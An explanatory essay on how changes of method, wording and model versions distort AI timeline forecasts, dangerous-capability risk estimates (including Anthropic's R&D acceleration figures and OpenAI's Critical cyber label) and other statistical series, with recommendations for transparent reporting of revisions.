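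This is a strong objection to the second forecast but hardly applies to the first. In the group's model, evidence of faster progress towards automated research brings every later milestone forward, because the model assumes that reaching those milestones only takes more AI research. Someone who rejects that assumption can accept all of METR's report and barely change their date for general superintelligence.

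### The UK institute's doubling time

The UK AI Security Institute cut its estimate of the doubling time for AI's abilities in cyber tasks from 8 months to 4.7, which raises the implied growth from about 2.8-fold a year to 5.9-fold. The estimate describes measured progress, so the passage of time doesn't change it the way it changes a median arrival date.

The cut in the estimated doubling time could come from new models, new tasks, a different allowance of computing per attempt or a later starting date for the trend. New models alone could explain it only if recent progress had been very fast. Suppose the old estimate covered 24 months and three doublings, and the new one covers the same period plus six more months. An average doubling time of 4.7 months over all 30 months requires 6.4 doublings, so 3.4 of them would have to fall in the last six months, or about one every eight weeks. If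 the new trend line starts later and leaves out a slow early period, recent progress could have been much slower than that.

A large cut soon after the previous estimate is therefore more likely to include a change of period or method than a reader would guess from the headline. Changing the period can still make sense, because someone planning defences cares more about the recent pace than the average since the first chatbots. The institute, or anyone with its data, could settle this with the same two-by-two table, fitting both the old and new models with both the old and new methods.

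### "They keep changing the date"

A common argument against the AI Futures Project is that its date keeps changing, so the forecast is worthless.

The forecast dates have moved, but less than the headlines imply, because part of the delay reported in January 2026 came from comparing different statistics. Kokotajlo's median for AGI still moved from 2027 to December 2030 in a single year, through a series of revisions that were all toward later dates. Time passing without AGI explains at most about one year of that shift.

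A forecaster who never changed a date would be ignoring the evidence, so critics have to show that these dates moved too much or for bad reasons. Revisions of a few years are not obviously too large for Lifland, whose 80% range in August was 43 years wide. Kokotajlo's range was a little over three years, from January 2027 to April 2030, so a one-year shift is a larger surprise given his stated uncertainty.

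The best case for bad reasons comes from titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). One version of the time-horizon model assumed that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes *T* months, an unlimited number of doublings then fit into a limited time:

$$T + 0.9\,T + 0.9^2\,T + \dots = 10\,T$$

With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the model has AI passing every possible time horizon within 45 months, wherever it starts. Getting from one hour to 1,000 hours takes 29 months, and starting from one minute adds only seven months, compared with 27 if the doubling time stayed constant. The measured starting horizon is supposed to drive the forecast in a model like this, but it has little effect on the date. The date depends mainly on the assumed curve, for which titotal found little justification.

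This objection is right about that version of the model. Lifland corrected the model in the summer of 2025 and moved his own median for AGI later by two years. But he had already set his median for a superhuman coder later than the model's because he expected it to contain mistakes, so the model's failure did not carry over fully to his forecast. According to its authors, the group's next model erred in the opposite direction by making the speed-up of November 2026 too unlikely. Two failures in two years are a good reason to trust any single edition less and to want wider ranges than its authors give, but not to assume that the true date is later, since the errors were in opposite directions.

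An inaccurate forecast can still have value if it is closer than the alternatives. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75% as more data came in. The February data would already have given 75% or 84% if they had averaged over individual predictions instead of categories. The forecasters were grading themselves, but a scenario that overstates the pace by a third to a half is still far closer than one in which little happens. Naam, who thinks these forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work, grants that the forecasters have in many cases been "stunningly accurate".

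A missed date should reduce a forecaster's credibility by an amount that depends on the stated probabilities. As thezvi points out in *AI #194*, if a forecaster is well calibrated, half of all events will happen later than the forecaster's median. Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally, and one gives a 70% chance to a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 while the other gives 20%. If the year ends without one, the probability that the first forecaster is the better guide should fall from 50% to 27%. If one arrives, it should rise to 78%.

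## Risk judgements built from shallow and deep tests

A developer has to judge a model's dangers before release, using whatever tests it has finished by then, whereas a forecaster can wait until the year ends and compare the forecast with what happened. The developer usually starts with automated tests, such as questions on virology or attempts to break into a practice network, which are cheap enough to run on every version of a model. Specialists then try to get dangerous help out of the model, which the industry calls expert red-teaming. Occasionally researchers run a human trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others without it. Finally, someone at the company compares the results with a threshold in its safety policy and decides which protections the model needs.

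The resulting risk judgement is a composite estimate even if the company publishes only a word. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic took 186 pages to rate four kinds of threat, none of them above "low". One rating had risen from "very low". A reader can't tell from the ratings alone whether the models had become more dangerous or the tests less reassuring.

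### Ruling out and establishing

A shallow test usually covers one requirement of a dangerous task. If a model can't answer basic questions about growing viruses, it can't guide a beginner through growing one, so a clear failure may rule out the danger. A pass shows only that the model meets that requirement. The beginner still needs materials and practical skill, and has to work out what went wrong when the cells die.

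Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. Of dangerous models, 98% would pass a certain quick test, but so would half of the harmless ones. If the model fails:

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.02}{0.2 \times 0.02 + 0.8 \times 0.5} \approx 1\%$$

If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous rises only to 33%. The test can come close to establishing that the model is safe, but not that it is dangerous.

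As models improve, more of the harmless ones pass too. Once 95% of harmless models pass, a pass leaves the developer's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous at about 20%, where it started. Something like this happened to Anthropic's tests of whether AI could automate research. The best of these tests had saturated by August, according to rud.is, and Anthropic kept its rating at "low" with noticeably less confidence.

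A failure can also mislead, because testers may not draw out a model's full ability. If poor prompts or refusals make a fifth of dangerous models fail the original test, a model that fails still has a 9% chance of being dangerous, instead of 1%.

"Cannot rule out" is therefore a statement about evidence. A developer can truthfully say it about a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous and about one with a 60% chance. It can also become true of an unchanged model when someone finds a flaw in the test that had ruled out the danger.

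Being unable to rule out a danger can still be a good reason to act. If protections cost *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, they are worth having if the probability of that loss exceeds *C*/*L*. For a loss 20 times the cost, that threshold is 5%. Anthropic put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Two months later, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, although it said it had no definitive evidence of the danger.

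### When one factor gets a deeper study

Developers and outside analysts sometimes break a risk into steps and multiply their probabilities. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some group attempts an attack, a 20% chance that the model gives it the help it lacks, and a 10% chance that the group then succeeds:

$$0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 1\%$$

The 20% came from a quick automated test. A better study, with experts and real equipment, puts that factor at 5%:

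$$0.5 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.25\%$$

The estimate has fallen by three-quarters and the world is unchanged. It may well be a better estimate, but nobody has become any safer.

Another artificial jump can occur with the next model. If the developer has time only for the quick test, and the new model also scores 20% on it, the published risk rises from 0.25% back to 1%, even though both models got the same result on the only test they both took.

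One deep study also improves the precision of the product only modestly. If each of the three original factors could independently be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of about 6.7. Narrowing the middle factor to within a factor of 1.5 reduces this only to about 5, so the new range runs from 0.05% to 1.25% and still includes the old estimate of 1%.

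Choosing which factors to study in depth can also introduce bias. If a company commissions deep studies only where a quick result looks alarming, it will correct errors that overstated its risks but not errors that understated them, so its published risk estimates will tend to fall.

Finally, the study has to cover the groups that would actually try, because the middle factor describes those groups. A result for beginners can't replace one for trained biologists.

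### A laboratory trial with novices

Biology has one deep study of this kind, a randomised trial of AI models from mid-2025. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory work with or without AI help. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

The percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the ratio between the two rates has a 95% interval of very roughly 0.2 to 2.8, so AI help may have made completion anywhere from much rarer to nearly three times as common. The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence that they gave no help.

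A post-hoc analysis, meaning one that the researchers chose after seeing the results, estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the whole sequence. If the sequence had three independent steps, a 1.4-fold gain on each would make completing all three 2.7 times as likely, which would mean about 14 successes. Either the true gain per task is smaller, or AI mostly helped people who then got stuck at another step.

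The benchmark-based judgements of the same period sounded more worrying, since both Anthropic and OpenAI had just added protections against biological misuse. The trial doesn't show that the companies were wrong. They had said that they could not rule out serious help to novices, and a trial with nine successes in total can't rule out a sizeable effect either. It would contradict a stronger claim, such as that a typical novice with a chatbot could now do the work.

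Developers have since released much stronger models and tested them mostly with shallow methods. The trial found no significant effect, but this doesn't show that the risk is still small, even if the newest models score only somewhat higher on virology questions. Joining the old deep result to the new shallow one requires knowing how a given rise in test scores affects laboratory work. The trial covered only one generation of models, so it can't show how the effect changes as scores rise. The effect could stay near zero for years and then grow quickly once models can help a novice work out why an experiment failed.

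Giving the 2025 models the new tests would show how far scores have moved. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with a current model to learn how many more novices would finish.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyber capability. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at that level. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that links capabilities to protections. Under the 2025 version, a model qualifies if, for example, it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

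OpenAI could have made both statements, 25 days apart, about an unchanged model if it finished its tests in between. Astra could also have improved in August, through further training or better tools, but someone who reads the statements as two measurements will assume that it improved a great deal. Suppose OpenAI applies the label when it thinks the chance of Critical capability is above 50%, and new evidence from its tests raised its estimate from 20% to 70%. Outsiders couldn't distinguish this from a case where OpenAI became more cautious and lowered its threshold to 10% while its estimate stayed at 20%.

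New evidence seems the most likely main cause of the change, because finishing a set of difficult tests within a month is ordinary, while a leap across the top threshold in that time would be unusual. The dates and labels can't confirm this, but OpenAI could by running the same tests on the August and September versions of the model. Without that comparison, the September statement supports the claim that OpenAI judged Astra to need the protections for a Critical model, but not the claim that AI crossed a threshold in cyber capability between 7 August and 1 September.

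### AI's acceleration of research at Anthropic

Anthropic's most important threshold for AI research is the point at which AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. Its early evidence was shallow. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, relying partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, because the survey was small and its questions were coarse, and because the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work.

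Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that by August Anthropic was saying in a public document that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just below 2 for the speedup factor. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

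The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" is accurate for a factor of 1.97, but a reader could imagine 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought these models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

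Anthropic then reported speed-ups in two system cards, the documents about tests and risks that a company publishes with its models. It gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, and 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

| Figure | Origin | What it supports |
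|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 | Opus 5.5 system card | A floor. It sets no upper limit |
| 1.7 | Haiku 5.5 system card | A faster rise without the newest unreleased models |
| 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | METR, using Anthropic's index | Scores rose almost twice as fast after October 2025 as before |
| About 2 (1.3 to 3) | METR's overall judgement | Progress on well-specified tasks, from all causes, is probably about twice as fast |

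METR (2026) had also tested Opus 5.5 before its release, with ten business days of access to the model and five tasks, one of them a contest to train a small language model on a limited budget. It looked for signs of dramatic acceleration but did not set out to verify any threshold. In the later assessment, METR had 11 weeks, about 15 interviews and internal data on training, computing, code and staff surveys. But Brinsa points out that it neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. The later assessment was therefore deeper overall but had less access to the models, and METR relied on Anthropic's scores for the ones that raised its estimate.

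Those scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to an explanatory web page, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores link it to Epoch's public data, so the same score means different things on the two indexes. To measure acceleration, the analyst fits two straight lines to the scores, as Epoch does for its own index, and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

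If the index used to rise by 10 points a year, a rise of 17 gives a ratio of 1.7 and a rise of 19 gives 1.9. The ratio depends just as much on the earlier slope, and METR warned that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae. If 12.5 points a year is a fairer baseline, a rise of 19 gives about 1.5.

### Where the rise from 1.5 to 2 came from

The published figure rose by a third in about six weeks, but Anthropic's research did not speed up by a third in that time. The Opus card gave only a minimum, so a later estimate of 2 is consistent with it. All the figures describe much the same change since autumn 2025, so each figure already includes most of the real acceleration, and the differences between figures don't account for most of it.

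The step from 1.7 to 1.9 comes from adding unreleased models, according to METR's explanation as reported by Infobae. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Model 2 therefore existed before the Opus card, so including it widens the sample but adds no information about the weeks that followed. Model 4 comes closer to providing new information about that period. The scores needed to divide the extra 0.2 among the models are not public.

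Unreleased models also have no launch date, which could have created an artificial acceleration. Suppose staff get each model two months before the public does. A chart that dates released models by launch and unreleased ones by first internal use would show the last year of progress as taking ten months, overstating its pace by 20%. METR had the date when each unreleased model became available to most employees. Using the same kind of date for released models puts both on one timeline.

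The difference between 1.9 and "about 2" is little more than rounding and judgement. Deep access hardly changed the central figure, and METR's overall range is wider than the interval from the index alone. The access did add evidence about causes. METR became confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing used to train models) had not caused the acceleration, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with wide uncertainty.

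If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, AI alone has multiplied the pace by 1.8, or by about 1.7 if the causes multiply instead of adding. For AI alone to double the pace, as the threshold requires, the total multiplier would have to be between about 2.3 and 2.4. That is above METR's best estimate but well inside its range, so the assessment doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Thezvi reports that Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the company has probably crossed it. According to Hyperdimensional, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition.

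Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers. In informal polls in October, users of the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Even an accurate 12 could fit with a company that moves twice as fast. If AI speeds up 55% of the work in a project 12-fold and the rest, such as waiting for experiments to run, takes as long as before, the project finishes in half the time:

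$$\frac{1}{0.45 + 0.55/12} \approx 2$$

### The redacted evidence

Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report had several plausible interpretations, so even the unredacted report might not have settled the matter.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that helping competitors go faster would add to the danger METR is worried about. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that says it will soon reach a threshold where AI doubles its pace.

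McCandlish's argument is a fair reason to keep the recipe secret, but a weaker one for withholding the results. An outsider can see from public scores that Anthropic's models began to improve faster, but has to take the step to 1.9 and the 80% on trust. The redactions also make the next estimate harder to join to this one, because nobody outside Anthropic, except perhaps METR, can repeat the calculation on the same inputs. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk staff, with narrower rights to redact. That arrangement is separate from the November assessment, but it could let METR measure the same quantities in the same way next year.

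### What the sceptics dispute

Few of the sceptics deny that Anthropic's models have been improving faster. They mostly dispute the cause.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist makes the most specific case in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate of improvement didn't rise until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Nobody credited AI coding agents with the speed-up at OpenAI, because the agents weren't good enough yet. Perhaps Anthropic got the same gain from large-scale training in reasoning a year later.

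This explanation fits the timing well, and METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute it, since a better training technique can raise the pace without more compute. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but claims that AI's share grew afterwards. A single change of technique should give a faster but steady pace, whereas AI that speeds up its own development should keep increasing it. The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 with the newest models slightly favours METR's account, but the interval is wide, at 1.5 to 2.8.

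The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI. Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI, adds that the compute used to run models counts as well as the compute used to train them. Companies have also enormously increased the compute they use to run models, including those that write their code and analyse their experiments.

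This doesn't show that AI contributed little, because running those models is how AI contributes. But it does affect the forecast. If each further gain requires a much larger bill, the acceleration depends on how long investors will pay, and extrapolating a ratio of 2 leaves that out. Hyperdimensional also asks who specifies the "well-specified tasks", and suspects that it is mostly people. METR's figure supports the claim that AI is a powerful tool for making better AI, but not the claim that AI can plan and build its successor alone.

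### A deeper test and a stronger model at once

A join is hardest to interpret when the deeper test lowers the estimate just as a stronger model arrives. In the three-factor example, the old model scored 20% on the quick test, which gave a risk of 1%. The developer then ran the deep study on its new, stronger model and got 8% for the middle factor, so the published risk fell to 0.4%.

Suppose the developer also gives the new model the quick test, and it scores 40%. The quick test's result is five times too high for this model. If the same was true of the old model, its true factor was 4% and its risk was 0.2%. In that case, the risk has doubled even though the published estimate has fallen by more than half.

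This conclusion assumes that the quick test overstated both models' results by a factor of five, but the developer knows the factor only for the new model. If the old model's factor was between 2.5 and 10, the risk has stayed the same or grown up to fourfold. The risk has fallen only if the old model's factor was below 2.5, which would mean the quick test was much more accurate for the old model than for the new one. That could happen if, for instance, the new model had trained on questions like those in the test.

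Suppose the company's policy requires special protections above a risk of 0.5%. The new model is below that limit, so the company could drop the protections. By the same reasoning, the old model, at 0.2%, never needed them. But if the company chose 0.5% when all its estimates came from quick tests, the limit has the same bias as those estimates. Dividing the limit by five to correct for this gives 0.1%, and the new model's risk is four times that.

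## How to report a composite estimate and its revisions

In the last example, the published risk fell from 1% to 0.4% although the true risk had probably risen. The developer could keep readers from concluding that the true risk fell by printing both models' quick-test scores, 20% and 40%, beside the result of the deep study. Readers would then see that the new model scored twice as high on the only test both models took, and that the published figure fell because of a better study.

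Here, honest reporting means that readers can tell changes in the world from changes in the measurement. If the evaluator can't tell them apart, the evaluator should say so.

Publishing the data does not achieve this by itself. A developer could put every test result in a public archive and still announce a fall in risk. An analyst who spent a week on the archive might work out what had happened, but most people would see only the announcement.

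Smoothing an artificial jump is worse than leaving it visible, because its abruptness is a clue that it is artificial. Averaging over several editions, like blending two forecasts, turns the jump into a gradual change that people may take for steady progress.

### Four policies at a seam

An evaluator who changes methods has to decide what to do about the older results:

| Policy | Best case | Main cost |
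|---|---|---|
| Keep running the old method | The old test can still tell strong models apart | Two tests to pay for, one of them less and less relevant |
| Link the old results to the new ones | Many models of varied ability took both tests | The link has an error of its own, which grows outside the range of the overlap |
| Restate the past with the new method | The raw results survive, or the old models still run | Figures that people have already quoted no longer match the chart |
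| Leave a visible gap | There is no usable overlap | No long-run trend, and some readers will draw one anyway |

These policies can be combined. For example, NAEP has long run a separate trend assessment that mostly reuses old questions, alongside a main assessment whose content it updates.

Restating past figures can also make a correct forecast look wrong. Suppose someone bets in January that the longest time horizon will pass 14 hours by December. A model reaches 15 hours, but the evaluator then corrects its method and all figures fall by 20%, which puts the model at 12. The forecaster loses the bet on the restated series, even though AI improved as much as they expected. The bettors need to agree in advance which vintage of the series counts.

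How to handle a withdrawn model's score depends on what changed. If the evaluator kept the model's answers and changed only the scoring or the curve fitting, it can restate the score along with other models' results, as METR did in March 2026. If the tasks changed, the withdrawn model can't attempt the new ones. The next best choice is to convert its old score using a link based on models that took both versions, provided that some of them are about as weak as the withdrawn one. Otherwise its score should stay in the old units, with a gap separating it from the new scores.

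A saturated test rules out the first policy, since every strong model would score near the maximum. It also limits which models can be used to link the old test to a new one. Suppose three models score 45, 60 and 97 on the old test and 20, 35 and 85 on a harder one. The first two models each score 25 points lower on the harder test, but the third scores only 12 points lower because its old score was close to the maximum. Including the third model would cut the average difference to about 21 points and make every converted older score about 4 points too high, so the link should use only the first two.

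An evaluator that finds an error in its estimates should restate them for every model without delay. Linking the old figures to the corrected ones would treat the mistaken figures as a legitimate alternative scale. The evaluator should keep the old figures available and label them as wrong, so that people who find them quoted elsewhere can learn what happened.

### Flags and the Census Bureau's AI question

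Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, attaches a letter to any figure that needs a warning, such as *b* for a break in the series, *d* for a different definition and *p* for a provisional value. Its publications use a vertical bar instead of *b*. A statistical code list hosted on R-universe defines a break as an observation whose content or method differs from the previous one's.

A flag is easy to add, and it stops careful users from comparing the wrong figures. But it doesn't show the size or even the direction of the change's effect, so nobody can use it to correct a comparison. When new definitions of who counts as employed or unemployed took effect in the EU's labour force survey in 2021, Eurostat did more than flag the resulting breaks. Eurostat (2022) describes how it corrected for them to give users continuous series for the main indicators.

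The US Census Bureau, for example, changed how it measures AI use without linking the old figures to the new ones. It surveys American firms every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, the bureau asked until October 2025 whether a firm had recently used AI "in producing goods or services". In November it broadened the question to cover any business function, which added tasks such as writing advertisements or organising the accounts.

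The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025 on the old question. On the new question, the share was 17.3% in November. The earlier rise of about 0.27 points a month would have added only about half a point in those two months, so nearly seven of the 7.3 points gained between September and November probably came from the new wording.

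The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that, on the new question, the share moved between 17% and 20% from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, a rise of at most three percentage points. Comparing September's 10%, which came from the old question, with the spring's 20% would make AI use appear to have doubled in eight months.

The bureau explained the change of wording in that article, and the Federal Reserve (2026) did so in a note under its own chart of the data. But the Federal Reserve wrote above the chart that about 9% of firms planned in early 2025 to use AI within six months, and shortly afterwards that over 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026. The new wording also applies to the question about plans, so a reader who skips the note may think that firms' interest in AI has more than doubled. Poleg handles the same data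 better on his site *Old/New*, where he plots the two wordings separately and warns against reading the jump as pure growth.

A bridge study like NAEP's would measure the effect directly by sending each wording to a random half of the firms in the same two weeks. With 5,000 replies to each version, the estimate of a seven-point gap would have a standard error of only about 0.7 points.

### Revision tables and the payroll dispute of 2025

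The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates each month how many jobs employers have added. It publishes a first figure before all the employers in its sample have replied, then revises it over the next two months as late replies arrive. Once a year it also adjusts the series to match tax records. A table with a column for each edition keeps all the vintages in view:

| Jobs added in 2025 | June edition | July edition | August edition |
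|---|---|---|---|
| May | 139,000 | 144,000 | 19,000 |
| June | | 147,000 | 14,000 |
| July | | | 73,000 |

The August jobs report cut the previous figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. Someone who compared July's 73,000 with the 147,000 first published for June would conclude that hiring had halved, but June's revised figure was 14,000, which would mean hiring had picked up. Comparing July with the revised June figure isn't quite fair either, because July's figure had not yet been revised. It is safest to compare first estimates with first estimates, or final ones with final ones.

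On 1 August 2025, the day BLS published these revisions, President Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. He called the figures rigged and offered no evidence. BLS had published the old and new figures in the same release and attributed the revisions to late replies and recalculated seasonal adjustments. The revisions were unusually large, so it was reasonable to ask whether the survey was working well. But once the late replies were in, the only alternative to revising was to keep figures that BLS had good reason to think were wrong.

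A revision table therefore doesn't protect a publisher from hostile readers, who may even cite it against the publisher. Fixed publication dates and rules help because they make it harder to argue that someone timed a revision to suit a purpose. An AI company that evaluates its own models has more to prove than a statistical office, since it can choose both what to revise and when.

### The temperature chart of 1999

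The cover of the World Meteorological Organization's 1999 climate statement showed a chart of northern temperatures over the past thousand years. Thermometer records don't go back that far, so the chart relied on tree rings and other natural records for the earlier centuries. Some tree-ring series follow measured temperatures for a while and then diverge from them, as one series in the chart did when it declined after 1960. Scientists at the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit, who supplied the chart, cut that series off at 1960 and continued the line with thermometer data. The caption listed both kinds of record among the sources but didn't indicate the cut or where the thermometer data began.

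In November 2009 about 1,000 of the unit's emails became public without its permission. In one, from 1999, a scientist described using a "trick" to "hide the decline". The university commissioned an independent review under Sir Muir Russell, which reported in 2010 and found the chart misleading on both counts. The review had no objection to cutting a series short or splicing, but thought the scientists should have made both steps plain, ideally in the figure itself and certainly in the caption or text. It also accepted that "trick" can mean a clever technique, and found that researchers had discussed the problem with tree rings openly in their papers.

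Thermometer and tree-ring records both cover the years after 1960, but they disagree. That disagreement is evidence about how far to trust tree rings for centuries without thermometers, and cutting the tree-ring series at 1960 removed it.

RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists, replied that hardly anyone had heard of the chart before the emails came out, and that the review was wrong to call it an icon. If so, the chart misled few people in its first ten years. But the label was still missing, and by 2009 that looked to many people like deceit. RealClimate also favoured more openness about how scientists produce prominent figures. It said scientists had rarely documented such details "mainly because no-one thought it particularly interesting", which is probably why most seams go unlabelled.

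### Charts, tables and headlines

People read a line between two points as change in one quantity, so a chart should not draw a line across the seam between two evaluations unless the evaluator has linked them. Converted values should have a different marker from measured ones. If the units differ, two panels are clearer than one.

For models in the overlap, a report should show the old and new values side by side, as METR's table of January 2026 does. If a chart shows only the new value, readers who remember the old one may assume the model changed.

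A comparison should use the same statistic for both estimates. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the share was 32%, because large firms use AI more. Both numbers are sound, but comparing the 32% with September's 10% would make AI use appear to triple because of changes in wording and weighting. The newspapers that compared the AI Futures Project's most likely year with a later median made the same kind of mistake.

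If a test can't measure beyond 16 hours, a chart should show a model that exceeds that limit as an arrow pointing up from 16, labelled "at least 16 hours". A trend fitted to the data should also treat the result as a lower bound, so that any line passing above 16 on that date is compatible with it. Treating the result as exactly 16 pulls the line down.

Each figure needs the date of its edition as well as the date of the model, and old editions should remain online. A change log can then record what the evaluator changed, why, and how far each figure moved. An entry such as "methodology improvements" is too vague to be useful. The log can also help readers spot one-sided corrections. If corrections were equally likely to raise or lower a company's risk estimates, the chance that at least nine out of ten would lower them would be only about 1%. That pattern would be a reason to ask how the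 company chooses what to re-examine.

Finally, a headline about a change should name its cause:

| Misleading headline | Clearer headline |
|---|---|
| Firms' use of AI jumps from 10% to 17% in two months | 17% of firms use AI for some purpose; narrower question had given 10% |
| Risk from new AI model down 60% | Deeper study lowers risk estimate, but new model scores higher on shared test |
| Forecasters delay AGI by three years | Forecasters' median for AGI stays at 2030 |

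### Current reporting standards

Existing standards for reporting AI evaluations already cover some of this. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose 28 criteria for how developers report benchmark results on chemical and biological dangers. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. A reviewer gives a report one point, half a point or none for each criterion.

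Several criteria would help a reader find a seam. A report has to specify which version of the model the developer tested and, if that is not the released version, how much the two versions differ in capability. It has to give the active safeguards, the number of runs and the uncertainty. For full marks, it must also state which scores would count as evidence for or against a dangerous capability, and whether the developer chose those scores before running the test.

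The developer must also explain any departure from the scoring or testing method that the benchmark's designer recommended. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of ProtocolQA, a benchmark about laboratory protocols. When OpenAI tested o3, it changed the questions from multiple choice to open-ended to make the test harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but comparing o3's score with an earlier multiple-choice score would make o3 look worse than it is.

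But STREAM applies to one document at a time, and its summary checklist has no question about changes since the developer's previous report. Two successive reports could both get full marks and still mislead readers about the progress between them. If each report described its departures from the designer's method, a careful reader could tell that the method had changed, but not how much the change affected the results.

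*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports on leading models against the STREAM standard. All three date from the spring of 2025, before the standard existed, so the comparison provides a baseline for later reports but doesn't test compliance. McCaslin and colleagues review other proposals that cover different gaps. Audit Cards describe the circumstances of an evaluation, such as its resources and whether anyone reviewed it independently, and the Agentic Benchmark Checklist includes reporting a benchmark's limitations.

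Medicine has a precedent for the missing question. CONSORT, the checklist for reporting clinical trials that McCaslin and colleagues cite as a success, asks researchers to report important changes to their methods after a trial began, with the reasons. A supplement to STREAM could be equally short:

- What has changed in the method since the last report, and why?
- Which models have results under both methods, and what are those results?
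- Which earlier figures does the change affect, and has the developer restated or linked them?
- How large is the headline change under each method alone?

Secrecy need not prevent this. Under STREAM, a company can leave sensitive details out of its public report if it shares them with an independent body that confirms receiving them. Such a body could also confirm that a company used the same secret questions and safeguards in two successive tests.

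### A model revision notice

The Larkfield Institute is an invented evaluator that publishes the percentage of office tasks each AI model completes. In March it replaces 40 of its 100 tasks and tests a new model, Tern 3. Its notice might read:

> **New tasks raise scores by 8 or 9 points. Tern 3 leads by 5, which may be chance**
>
> We have replaced 40 tasks whose instructions were unclear. All four models that took both sets scored higher on the new one, so its scores are not comparable with those in our October edition. On the new tasks, Tern 3 scores 5 points more than Plover 2, the previous leader (95% interval −1 to 11). We could not retest Tern 1 because its developer has withdrawn it. We have also corrected a scoring error that added 2 points to Plover 1's October result. The October edition remains online, with a note about the error.
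>
> | | Old tasks, as published in October | Old tasks, corrected | New tasks |
> |---|---|---|---|
> | Tern 1 | 31 | 31 | Not tested |
> | Tern 2 | 42 | 42 | 50 |
> | Plover 1 | 50 | 48 | 57 |
> | Plover 2 | 55 | 55 | 63 |
> | Tern 3 | | 59 | 68 |

Here is another version of the same facts:

> **AI's office skills leap 13 points in five months**
>
> Tern 3 completes 68% of tasks in our improved test, a new record. The previous best, set by Plover 2 in October, was 55%.
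>
> | October | March |
> |---|---|
> | 55% | 68% |

A reader of the second version can't work out how many of the 13 points separate the two models on the same tasks, although every number in it is correct and the word "improved" is a clue to the change of tasks. The difference on the same tasks is 4 or 5 points, and the new tasks account for the other 8 or 9. As with forecast revisions, the split depends on which change we count first. A footnote about an updated method would warn the reader but wouldn't supply these numbers.

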